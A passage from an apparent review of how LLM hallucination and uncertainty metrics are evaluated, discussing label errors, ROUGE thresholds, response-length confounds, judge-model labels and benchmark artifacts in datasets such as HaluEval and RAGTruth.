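Here U is the estimate for one source and M is the metric. The result is 0 if the two are independent. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it can detect a relationship that is not a steady rise or fall, such as a metric that is high for both very easy and very hard questions. But it has no sign, so a metric that falls as uncertainty rises could get the same value as one that rises with it. This is a serious drawback, given how many uncertainty scores had the wrong sign on RAGTruth.

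The metrics had different profiles. A metric designed to isolate epistemic uncertainty shared much more information with the epistemic estimate on mathematics and trivia questions. Stated confidence shared little information with most sources of uncertainty on mathematics questions. Guo and colleagues scaled the values separately for each source, so the profiles show which metric is most closely related to a source but not whether the relationship is strong.

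The profiles are also only as accurate as the four estimates. Guo and colleagues tested the estimates by using them to predict which questions a model answered correctly less than 70% of the time. The epistemic estimate had average AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on three datasets. Some of this success is guaranteed, because a model that usually gets a question right must give mostly identical answers, which have fairly low entropy. The surface-form and aleatoric estimates were close to chance on most datasets, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.61. Guo and colleagues suggest that the questions were too short and clear to contain much ambiguity.

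That may be right, but then the check could not have validated these two estimates. Testing a measure of ambiguity requires ambiguous questions. The surface-form estimate is also flawed because it measures how much the paraphrases differ from the question rather than whether the model's answers change with the wording. A model that paraphrases freely but answers every version identically would get a high score for a weakness it doesn't have. The profiles have some practical value. A ranking of metrics for a task based on them scored 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.93 for a random order.

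Findings that metrics duplicate each other and findings that they differ mostly come from different comparisons. Duplication appears among scores that share token probabilities, grades or a similarity measure, while the clearest differences appear between families, such as stated confidence and the sequence score. Two of the studies could conflict only on the sequence score and CoCoA, which Hobelsberger and colleagues describe as different facets but Agnimo and colleagues found to rank responses similarly. The correlations from Agnimo and colleagues are better evidence on this pair because they compare the scores directly on the same responses. They also fit the near-equal AUROCs that Hobelsberger and colleagues report.

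### Faithfulness and factuality metrics

Metrics that compare an answer with a source or a reference might seem more likely to agree, because they check something outside the model. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found that they mostly do not. They tested six sets of metrics on four datasets, with 37 models of 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The main metrics used quite different methods:

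- Knowledge-BertScore compares the meaning of the response with that of the source;
- UniEval's consistency score comes from a model trained to evaluate text;
- Q² generates questions from the response, answers them from the source and compares the answers;
- Critic is an entailment classifier trained on dialogue;
- a judge model chooses among descriptions of how the response relates to the source.

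The paper calls the judge "GPT-4", but it was GPT-4o mini, a smaller model.

Rank correlations among these metrics were weak or absent on most datasets, though Knowledge-BertScore and Q² had a mild positive correlation on all of them. On Begin, a collection of dialogues based on source documents, the consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with the judge. The metrics are supposed to measure whether the source supports the response on this dataset, so the negative correlation is a failure of convergent validity and not just a difference between faithfulness and factuality.

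Agreement with labels was uneven too. People labelled the responses in Begin. In HaluEval, the other dataset with labels, the false responses are ones that ChatGPT generated as hallucinations, so the label records how a response was made. Kulkarni and colleagues scored Critic and the judge with weighted F1, which averages the F1 for hallucinated and sound responses in proportion to their numbers. They put the random baseline at 0.50 to 0.56. A stricter baseline is a metric that calls every response hallucinated. If p is the share of responses that really are hallucinated, such a metric scores:

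weighted F1 = 2p² / (1 + p)

In the CMU part of Begin, p is 0.83, so labeling everything as hallucinated scores 0.75. The table compares this baseline with Critic and the judge.

| Dataset | Everything "hallucinated" | Critic | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin CMU | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Begin TC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Begin WoW | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
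| HaluEval questions | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Kulkarni and colleagues concluded that the judge, which had the best average, was the most reliable metric. But on Begin TC it did slightly worse than a rule that ignores the response. Critic did well by this standard on only one of the three Begin sets. On HaluEval it did roughly as well as random guessing, and its training on dialogue did not help with HaluEval's dialogues.

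The same imbalance can make bad metrics appear to agree. For more than 80% of responses in Begin CMU and TC, the consistency score and Knowledge-BertScore were both correct. But both labelled almost every response as hallucinated, so they were almost always both correct when a response was hallucinated. The researchers chose the cut-off for each score that maximised its weighted F1. When a score separates the classes poorly and most responses are hallucinated, the best cut-off may put every response in the larger class. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would show that this agreement is uninformative.

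Weak correlations also need careful interpretation. Random error lowers them, and so does a dataset in which nearly all the responses are alike. Metrics may also score the same behaviour differently by design. Kulkarni and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores on Knowledge-BertScore but good scores from Critic and the judge. A refusal shares little content with the source, so a similarity metric scores it much like a fabricated answer, while the other two metrics don't penalize it because it makes no false claims. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because the metrics differ in whether they count an abstention as a failure.

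Combining the metrics did not give consistent results across datasets. Kulkarni and colleagues used a form of factor analysis to combine five of them into an ensemble. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.96 on Begin WoW and 0.93 on HaluEval's questions, but only 0.42 on HaluEval's dialogues, below the 0.50 they give as a random baseline. Factor analysis summarises what a set of scores has in common. When the scores have little in common, the summary may reflect whichever of them happen to vary together in a particular dataset, so what it measures can change between datasets.

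## Errors in the labels and the effect of response length

The AUROCs in the previous section were calculated as if the labels were correct. Most labels for factual answers come from a formula or a judge model, and both produce some wrong labels. Errors unrelated to the metric under test make it look worse than it is. But the metric can look better than it is if both it and the errors depend on some irrelevant property of the text. Researchers have studied response length more than any other such property.

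### How a shared bias raises an AUROC

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each group are wrong, so length doesn't help to find errors. The labelling rule marks every wrong answer as wrong, but it also marks half of the correct long answers as wrong. It therefore marks 125 answers as wrong, 75 of them long, and 75 as correct, 25 of them long. A detector that simply scores long answers higher has an AUROC of 0.63 against these labels (counting ties as half), although its AUROC against the truth is 0.50. A second detector, which ignores length, has an AUROC of 0.65 against the truth but only 0.62 against the labels, slightly below the length-based detector.

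Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when this can happen. Let A be a detector's true AUROC, a the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's score once the truth is known, their result simplifies to:

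measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (A − 0.5)

In the example, a is 1 and b is 0.8, so an AUROC of 0.65 becomes 0.62. Because the factor (a + b − 1) depends only on the labels, random labelling errors move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5. Apart from sampling noise, they do not change the order of the detectors if a + b is above 1. If the errors are related to the score, the formula no longer holds. The measured AUROC can then be too high or too low, by a different amount for each detector, and the ranking can change.

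The formula also implies that random errors cannot push a useful detector's AUROC above its true value, so if a detector does better against poor labels than against good ones, the poor labels probably share a bias with it. Features other than length can cause such a bias. For example, Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words in an answer can both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the answer's overlap with a reference.

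### ROUGE as a label

Many studies of hallucination detectors label answers with ROUGE-L, a formula developed for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the model's answer and a reference answer, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the model's answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, as in LongWiki's F1@K. The studies label an answer wrong if its F1 is below a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5.

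*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives two examples in which F1 leads to the wrong label. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered with a twelve-word sentence that named the author and gave the publication year, 1813. The reference was only "1813", so recall is 1, precision is 1/12 and F1 is 0.15, and the correct answer counts as wrong. Asked for the number of episodes in a television season, a model answered "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct at either threshold.

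A correct answer of n words with a one-word reference has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), so it fails a threshold of 0.3 if it has six or more words and a threshold of 0.5 if it has four or more. A model that answers in full sentences will fail on most questions with one-word references, even when its answers are correct.

Santilli and colleagues found that agreement between ROUGE-L F1 and human raters depended heavily on the threshold, and that the best threshold varied with the task and with how wordy the answers were. A badly chosen threshold can give almost every answer the same label. Using recall alone removes the dependence on length, because the calculation no longer includes the number of words in the model's answer. But a response that lists several wrong answers alongside the right one could then be marked correct.

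### Detectors under two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* compared hallucination detectors under ROUGE labels and under labels from a judge model. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA, and 4,150 from SQuAD. They did not see the passages that contain SQuAD's answers. The prompt asked for the briefest possible answer and, in one condition, included five solved examples. Each answer received two labels, one from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and one from GPT-4o mini, which compared the answer with the reference.

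Three people then checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The published figures fit a sample with 70 wrong answers, of which each method flagged 67.

| Label | Answers flagged as wrong | Precision | Recall | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Judge model | 91 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

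ROUGE flagged 100 of the 130 acceptable answers, and the judge flagged 24. The paper's discussion describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing errors, but its table shows the reverse. Ordinary answers would produce fewer conflicts, so neither metric's precision applies outside this sample. ROUGE was also stricter than the judge on the full dataset. Without solved examples in the prompt, ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct. The gap shrank when the prompt included examples of short answers, with ROUGE marking 20.9% correct and the judge 35.8%.

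The choice of label greatly changed the detectors' results. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open without solved examples. eRank and LogDet are scores based on how widely the hidden states of a response spread.

| Score | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
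| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Under ROUGE labels, answer length was the best detector of hallucinations. Semantic entropy ranked fifth under ROUGE labels and first under the judge's. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that perplexity's AUROC fell 45.9%, from 0.852 to 0.584, but that percentage is relative to the lower number. Relative to the higher number, the drop is about 31%. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, it may be more informative to say that perplexity's advantage over chance shrank by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

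Random labelling errors cannot explain these differences, because they would have made the AUROCs under ROUGE lower than the true values. The judge's labels also contain errors, which may have lowered EigenScore's AUROC of 0.669. But even if those errors were random and as frequent as in the 200 hand-checked answers, the formula gives EigenScore a true AUROC of about 0.74, well below its 0.873 under ROUGE.

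ROUGE does not inflate every result. For Llama, perplexity's average AUROC across the three datasets was 0.715 under ROUGE and 0.725 under the judge, and semantic entropy's also hardly changed. ROUGE-based AUROCs in older papers therefore can't be corrected by subtracting a standard amount. The researchers had also adapted eRank as a new hallucination detector, and it looked promising until they replaced the ROUGE labels with the judge's.

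Much of the error in the labels seems to come from applying one fixed threshold to answers of very different lengths. Without a threshold, ROUGE scores were fairly informative about correctness. They separated the answers that the judge marked correct from those it marked wrong with an average AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. Four other automatic measures did worse, including BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of words.

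### Length as a rival detector

If a detector correlates strongly with length, length alone can explain its agreement with length-biased labels. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Squaring the correlation, as Cronbach and Meehl did for creativity and arithmetic, shows that length accounts for about 80% of the variance in EigenScore for Mistral. Semantic entropy's correlations were lower, at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. Perplexity's correlation changed sign, from 0.84 for Llama to −0.42 for Mistral, so a length correction developed on one model could make the problem worse on another.

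A detector can correlate strongly with response length without being redundant. Llama's perplexity correlated at 0.84 with length, but it predicted the judge's labels better than length did, with an average AUROC of 0.725 against 0.643 when the prompt had no solved examples, so the part of perplexity that length does not account for must carry information about errors.

The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of length by repeating sentences in Mistral's outputs, which made them longer without changing their claims. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. It also rose on the other two datasets. This may be because repetition lowers ROUGE scores. "It was 1813" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "1813", but the same sentence written twice has an F1 of 0.29 and is labelled incorrect. AUROC is used here to measure how well a detector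 finds false answers, so it should not rise when the truth of the answers has not changed. The paper does not name the detector or report how the labels shifted, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the labels and how much from the detector's scores.

Response length was a weaker detector under judge labels, but it still had some predictive value. The next table gives average AUROCs under judge labels for prompts with five solved examples.

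| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For Mistral, the average length of ten samples beat every detector in the study except semantic entropy. For Llama, the standard deviation of the lengths slightly beat EigenScore. Because identical answers have identical lengths, the standard deviation is partly a crude measure of agreement among samples, so the Llama result is weaker evidence about wordiness than it seems.

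Santilli and colleagues reached a different conclusion about length. They tested eight uncertainty scores on four datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters, using seven ways of labelling answers. They also collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers. Of the labelling methods, AlignScore and a judge model (Qwen2.5-72B) agreed best with the raters. Two length baselines, the number of tokens and the number of characters in an answer, were competitive with real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when the labels came from the judge or AlignScore.

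Both studies found that overlap labels exaggerate the value of length. They disagree about how much of that value survives under a judge, and several differences in design could explain this:

- Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief but complete sentence, which probably made the lengths more uniform. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for the briefest possible answer, and its models often ignored the instruction, so a one-word answer could sit beside one of more than 100 tokens.
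- The best length results in *The Illusion of Progress* come from ten samples, while Santilli and colleagues measured only the answer itself.
- Ranking last depends on the competition. Answer length had an AUROC of about 0.64 for both models in *The Illusion of Progress* when the prompt contained no examples, which was enough to beat weak detectors such as LogDet but not semantic entropy.
- Santilli and colleagues gave the models SQuAD's passages, and they used a different judge and mostly different models.

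Refusals may also help explain why answer length predicts the hallucination label. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination. With solved examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 924 SQuAD questions, about 27% of the responses labelled wrong. A refusal usually takes a sentence, while an answer that imitates the examples may take one word, so length can identify refusals without detecting any false statement. Llama's results fit this explanation. Adding the examples made refusals much more common on NQ-Open and SQuAD, and the AUROC of answer length rose from about 0.62 to 0.69 on both. On TriviaQA, where refusals stayed rare, the AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.64. But length predicted the label about as well for Mistral, which seldom refused, so refusals can't be the whole explanation. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is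 unknown.

### Confound or cause

Longer responses can also contain more errors even when the labels are correct. Agnimo and colleagues sorted the human-labeled responses in RAGTruth into five bands by length. For Llama 2 13B, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 0.27 in the shortest band to 0.85 in the longest.

Some increase is inevitable when a single error makes a whole response count as hallucinated. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a response with n claims contains at least one error is:

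1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, a response with 5 claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and a response with 20 claims has a 64% chance. The longer response is more likely to contain an error because it makes more claims, even though the model is equally reliable on each one.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether length itself causes errors by varying only the length they requested. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, and an automatic fact-checker verified each claim. The share of supported claims fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For 140 other topics, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Each claim was therefore also slightly more likely to be unsupported in longer responses.

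If every ten words contained one claim, a 100-word biography with a 5.5% error rate would have a 43% chance of containing an error. A 500-word biography would have a 94% chance at the same error rate. Raising the error rate to 9.5% would increase that only to 99%, so the number of claims accounts for most of the difference.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether errors cluster, which would undermine the arithmetic. An error in one claim made an error in the next only slightly more likely (a correlation of about 0.1) and had no detectable effect on later claims. They then planted false details in the first sentence of the biographies and let the model continue. The share of supported claims in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over all later sentences it was slightly higher than without the planted errors. This counts against one explanation in *The Illusion of Progress*,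 that early errors lead to longer answers with more mistakes. However, biographies by GPT-4o may differ from short answers by smaller models. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the decline in accuracy to the model running out of facts it can produce reliably. Accuracy fell more when the model wrote about one topic than when it wrote about several.

Whether response length is a confound depends on what the metric is supposed to measure. If it is meant to detect whether a response contains an error, length is one of the causes, and the metric should rise with the number of claims. The sequence score, which adds up the improbability of every token, does roughly this. If the metric is meant to measure how unsure the model is about what it has written, the number of claims is irrelevant, and a score that rises with it is confounded. An AUROC can therefore support using a score to detect responses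 with errors without showing that the score measures the model's uncertainty.

Counting a response as hallucinated only when a minimum share of its text is unsupported can reduce the effect of length, because a long response with one short error no longer counts. In RAGTruth, people marked unsupported text in 1,110 of Llama 2 13B's 1,959 responses. When Agnimo and colleagues required the marked text to make up at least 10% of the response, the number counted as errors fell by more than half, to 479. At 25%, it fell to 90.

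Length and error can also have a common cause. Harder mathematics problems need longer solutions and are easier to get wrong. RAGTruth's three types of task may likewise differ in typical response length and error rate. A model may also write more because it doesn't know the answer, in which case length is a symptom of the lack of knowledge that an uncertainty score is meant to detect. How a benchmark is built can also tie length to the label. In one set of paired answers to financial questions, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0.

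### What controlling for length can settle

Agnimo and colleagues grouped responses of similar length into five bands and compared scores within each band. For Llama 2 13B, token count had an AUROC of 0.75 over all responses, but the average within bands was only 0.54 to 0.57. If the error rate rose evenly across the bands, a response's band alone would give an AUROC of about 0.74. Length therefore predicts errors almost entirely through the large differences between short and long responses.

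The bands are most useful for testing whether a metric adds information beyond length. For Mistral, the sequence score and claim-conditioned probability did, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in all five bands. For both Llama models, the same two scores were near or below chance within bands. AttentionScore had looked much like a token count, but its within-band AUROC for Llama 2 13B rose from 0.50 to 0.77 as responses got longer, so in long responses it was also detecting something other than length.

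Stratifying by length cannot show why length and error go together, and Agnimo and colleagues say that their bands "do not isolate a causal effect". Token count would predict errors well overall but poorly within length bands if long responses contained more claims, if they came from a harder type of task, or if the model wrote more when it lacked the relevant information. In the last case, comparing only responses of equal length removes part of the signal and makes a valid uncertainty score look worse than it is. The method also needs responses that vary in length. On LongWiki, 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's usable responses reached the 256-token limit, which left almost no variation in length to stratify.

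Regression is an alternative to bands. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line that predicts an uncertainty score from length and kept the difference between the actual and predicted scores. They found that even metrics that already divide by length needed this correction. In translations, summaries and mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, the sequence score rose with length as expected, but perplexity and mean token entropy fell, so averaging over tokens had reversed the bias instead of removing it.

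In translation, quality hardly varied with length, so there was little genuine signal to lose. In mathematics, longer solutions were less often correct, and in summarisation, longer summaries scored slightly better. For those tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fitted a second line that predicts quality from length, and put that trend back:

corrected score = score − score predicted from length − quality predicted from length

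Subtracting quality raises the uncertainty score at lengths where answers tend to be worse. They report that the correction improved predictions of quality across the three kinds of task. But the second line is only as accurate as the quality measure it is fitted to. They measured the quality of summaries with AlignScore. If AlignScore scores longer summaries too highly, the correction builds that bias into the uncertainty score, which will then agree better with AlignScore because the two share a bias. Fitting the line to ROUGE scores would bring back the original problem in full.

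Researchers can also control for correctness and test whether a score still correlates with length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a confidence score taken from the start of an answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score's correlation with length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models, and shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 after controlling for correctness. On TriviaQA, correlations of −0.17 and −0.18 remained for two of the three models after the same control. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) looked only at correct answers and found that its score raised more false alarms on the longest ones. This check directly addresses whether a metric penalises length itself, but it depends on the labels being right.

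Finally, researchers can put a metric into a statistical model together with length to see how much the metric adds. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays. Length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the category of case raised it only to 0.858. Reporting only the 0.858 would have made these other features look far more useful than they were. On narrow questions with uniformly short answers, length did not help predict hallucinations (AUROC 0.449).

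### Judge models as labels

Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models over word overlap, and the evidence so far supports them. But judge models also make errors, and those errors are harder to predict than a formula's. About a quarter of the answers that GPT-4o mini flagged in the hand-checked sample were acceptable. That sample was deliberately difficult, but it covered only one model and one dataset, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* used the same judge for both models and all three datasets.

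Agnimo and colleagues relabelled their three HalluLens tasks with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge in place of Llama 3.1 70B. The ranking of the uncertainty scores hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.906 to 0.995, but the labels were less stable. On Mistral's LongWiki responses, the two judges agreed on only 71.86% of the verdicts, and their quality scores correlated at 0.43. On PreciseWikiQA, the Llama judge excluded 233 of Llama 2 7B's 2,000 responses as abstentions or unverifiable, while the Qwen judge excluded 511.

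If the judges' errors were mostly random, we would expect these stable rankings and unstable labels, since random errors leave the order of the detectors intact. But the rankings would also be stable if both judges had the same bias. Swapping one judge for another can't distinguish these possibilities, and Agnimo and colleagues note that neither result shows that the labels are correct.

A metric is especially likely to share a judge's bias when the same language model grades the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, because it can make the same mistake in both tasks. Santilli and colleagues suspect a similar problem with stated confidence, since the vocabulary and style that express confidence may also lead a judge to grade an answer more favorably. Grouping answers into length bands would not reveal either problem.

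Automatic fact-checkers for long texts also make errors. Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority on only 70% of them, mainly because it searches a single Wikipedia page for support. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because that fact is on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. A method that runs Google searches reached 84% agreement, and Zhao and colleagues' own method, which searches Google only when Wikipedia offers no support, reached 89%.

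People can correct labeling errors by hand when the test set is small enough. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) studied AI agents that fill in details their users never gave, such as the date of a flight. The study's automatic labels agreed with manual checks 89% of the time. The researchers used automatic labels for training but had a person verify every label in the test data.

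Even human labels are limited by the instructions given to raters. Santilli and colleagues told their raters to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and not to use their own knowledge or look anything up. High agreement between a judge and these raters shows that the judge recognises paraphrases of the reference. If the reference is out of date, the raters and the judge will both mark the correct answer as wrong.

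## Confounds built into hallucination benchmarks

Even when every label is right, a detector can score well by using clues that the choice of questions or the source of the answers gives to the labels. For example, if a language model wrote the false answers and people wrote the true ones, a detector can succeed by recognising a language model's style. It can also succeed by recognising history questions if a model makes most of its mistakes on them. A detector that relies on such clues would not be much use on answers that lack them.

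### Answers written for the test

HaluEval contains clues of the first kind. According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the false answers on instruction, and a filter then kept the difficult ones. The true answers to its 10,000 factual questions come from an older dataset. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question about which city two skyscrapers are in. The false answer is a full sentence that places both buildings in Albany, while a reference answer could be as short as "New York City". A program that labelled every full sentence as a hallucination would label this answer correctly.

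Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that benchmark construction explains much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 methods on six collections of answers with Llama 3.3 70B, and ran a few of them on eleven other models. They call four of the collections "teacher-forced", meaning the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. These are HaluEval, MedHallu (medicine), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and a set of legal questions. They describe the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated, meaning a model wrote its own answer, which was labeled afterwards.

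To measure the clues, they built a control that uses only text. It turns each answer into a list of word frequencies, with more weight on rare words, and computes the cosine between two lists:

control score = cos(words in the hallucinated answer, words in the reference answer)

The cosine is 1 if two answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. Because the control uses nothing from inside the model, Hussain and Kantarcioglu distrust any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's.

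The table gives some of their AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT, a probe the paper introduces, uses the changes in hidden states between four layers. Activation variance is a classifier based on how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. HaMI is another supervised probe, and INSIDE is the method behind EigenScore.

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
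|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | not given | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

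On HaluEval, the control reached an AUROC of 0.98 and DRIFT 0.96. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the DRIFT test on answers the model had written itself, its AUROC fell to 0.62. This comparison is their best evidence because the questions and the method stayed the same. New answers also need new labels and contain different errors, so the clue may not account for the whole 0.34 drop. But DRIFT's result on the supplied answers is a poor guide to how well it detects a model's own mistakes.

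The paper's broader claims fit its results less well. It reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table gives 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM, another probe. It says that only SAPLMA and DRIFT do reliably well on HaluBench, but HaMI reached 0.87 there and a method called answer expectation reached 0.97. It puts the control at about 0.5 on freely generated answers, but its table gives the control 0.77 on HaluBench and no figure on RAGTruth.

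Another claim is that the control explains 81% of the variance in the methods' AUROCs on the four teacher-forced collections. The control has one value per collection, so it can explain only the differences between the collections' averages. In the table, those differences make up about 5% of the variance, because most methods are near chance on all four collections. The 81% figure must come from a smaller selection of results.

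### What the text control measures

The control compares an answer with the reference, which a detector in ordinary use does not have. Most false answers differ in wording from the true one because they state something else. A high AUROC for the control can therefore result from the difference between true and false answers rather than a flaw in the benchmark. The published formula also does not specify how to score a correct answer. If the program compares every answer with the reference, and the correct answer is the reference, the correct answer automatically scores a perfect 1.

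The control is fairer when the prompt contains both answers, because the model can then compare them too. But *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests, describes each HaluEval prompt as containing either factual or hallucinated content, which the model has to judge. That format leaves the reference out of the prompt, although a detector could still recognise ChatGPT's style. The control's 0.98 is therefore a poor estimate of how much of another paper's HaluEval result is spurious.

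Equal AUROCs do not show that a detector and the control use the same information. For example, two scores that each flag 60 of 100 hallucinated answers and none of 100 sound ones both have an AUROC of 0.80. If they have only 20 flagged answers in common, together they flag all 100 hallucinated answers.

The 0.05 rule can also be too lenient. A model's hidden states contain much more information about a text than word frequencies do, so a probe could beat the control by a wide margin and still rely on style. A better control would be a classifier trained on the text of the answers without the reference. Researchers could then check whether a detector still separates true from false among answers that this classifier cannot tell apart.

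TruthfulQA offers somewhat better evidence that probes pick up more than wording. SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.75 there, compared with 0.69 for the control. Across the 12 models, its score ranged from 0.63 for Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest, to 0.87 for Qwen2.5 72B, the largest. A probe that detects factual knowledge should work better in models that contain more of it. Activation variance scored only 0.27. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the false answers on TruthfulQA are myths to which the model assigns high confidence, so its hidden states vary little. Reversing the score would give 0.73, but a researcher would first have to know that the errors were of this kind.

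### Near-chance results on RAGTruth

The nearly 18,000 responses in *RAGTruth* (2024) are ordinary model outputs, so they should contain no deliberate falsehoods. If the detectors in *PARALLAX* measure hallucination, they should do better than chance on these responses. But poor results could also come from several features of the experiment.

Six models wrote RAGTruth's responses: three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*LUMINA*, 2025). Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested different models, including Llama 3.3 70B. If Llama 3.3 70B was given the existing responses, its hidden states reflect how it processes another model's text and may contain little about whether that model was uncertain. If it wrote new responses instead, RAGTruth's human labels do not apply to them.

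Agnimo and colleagues fed each response back through the model that had written it and did find some signal on RAGTruth, mostly in scores that tend to rise with response length. The probability score in *PARALLAX* reached only 0.52, but it averages over tokens, which removes most of the effect of length. Perplexity, its closest equivalent in the Agnimo study, also did no better than chance, so the two studies agree on averaged probabilities.

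Sample size also matters. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth responses, split 153 to 347 between the two labels. A useless score would fall within about 0.055 of 0.5 in 95% of such samples, so a spread from 0.43 to 0.57 over some twenty methods is only a little wider than chance would produce. The data rule out a strong signal for those methods but not a weak one. The paper also describes holding out a fifth of each collection for testing. If the RAGTruth figures come from only those 100 responses, the margin is about 0.12.

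According to the appendix, all generation used a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick its most probable token every time. If this includes the ten samples that INSIDE and SelfCheckGPT need, the samples would have been nearly identical, and neither method could have worked. INSIDE's AUROC was exactly 0.50, or chance level, on four of the six collections.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared other detectors on HaluEval and on RAGTruth's question-answering task. The detectors' AUROCs show that hallucinations in RAGTruth are detectable.

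| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on each benchmark | 0.999 | 0.871 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Judge model with access to the source | 0.815 | 0.825 |

The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on HaluEval, where it could learn what ChatGPT's deliberate errors look like, and clearly worse on the natural errors in RAGTruth. The judge model, which had no examples to learn from, did equally well on both. One would expect this pattern if HaluEval's false answers are recognisable by style. Chen and colleagues also plotted numerical representations of the texts, and HaluEval's false answers were separate from the true ones, while RAGTruth's were mixed in with them. However, the benchmarks differ in other ways. The typical RAGTruth source is about four times as long, which makes answers harder to check.

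SelfCheckGPT's score of 0.91 on HaluEval is hard to reconcile with its 0.43 in *PARALLAX*. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the comparison answers, although neither had written the answers being tested. A strong model will usually answer HaluEval's questions correctly, so a false answer will disagree with its samples. SelfCheckGPT's score then reflects agreement with a better-informed model rather than the consistency of the model that wrote the answer.

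### Where HaluBench's false answers came from

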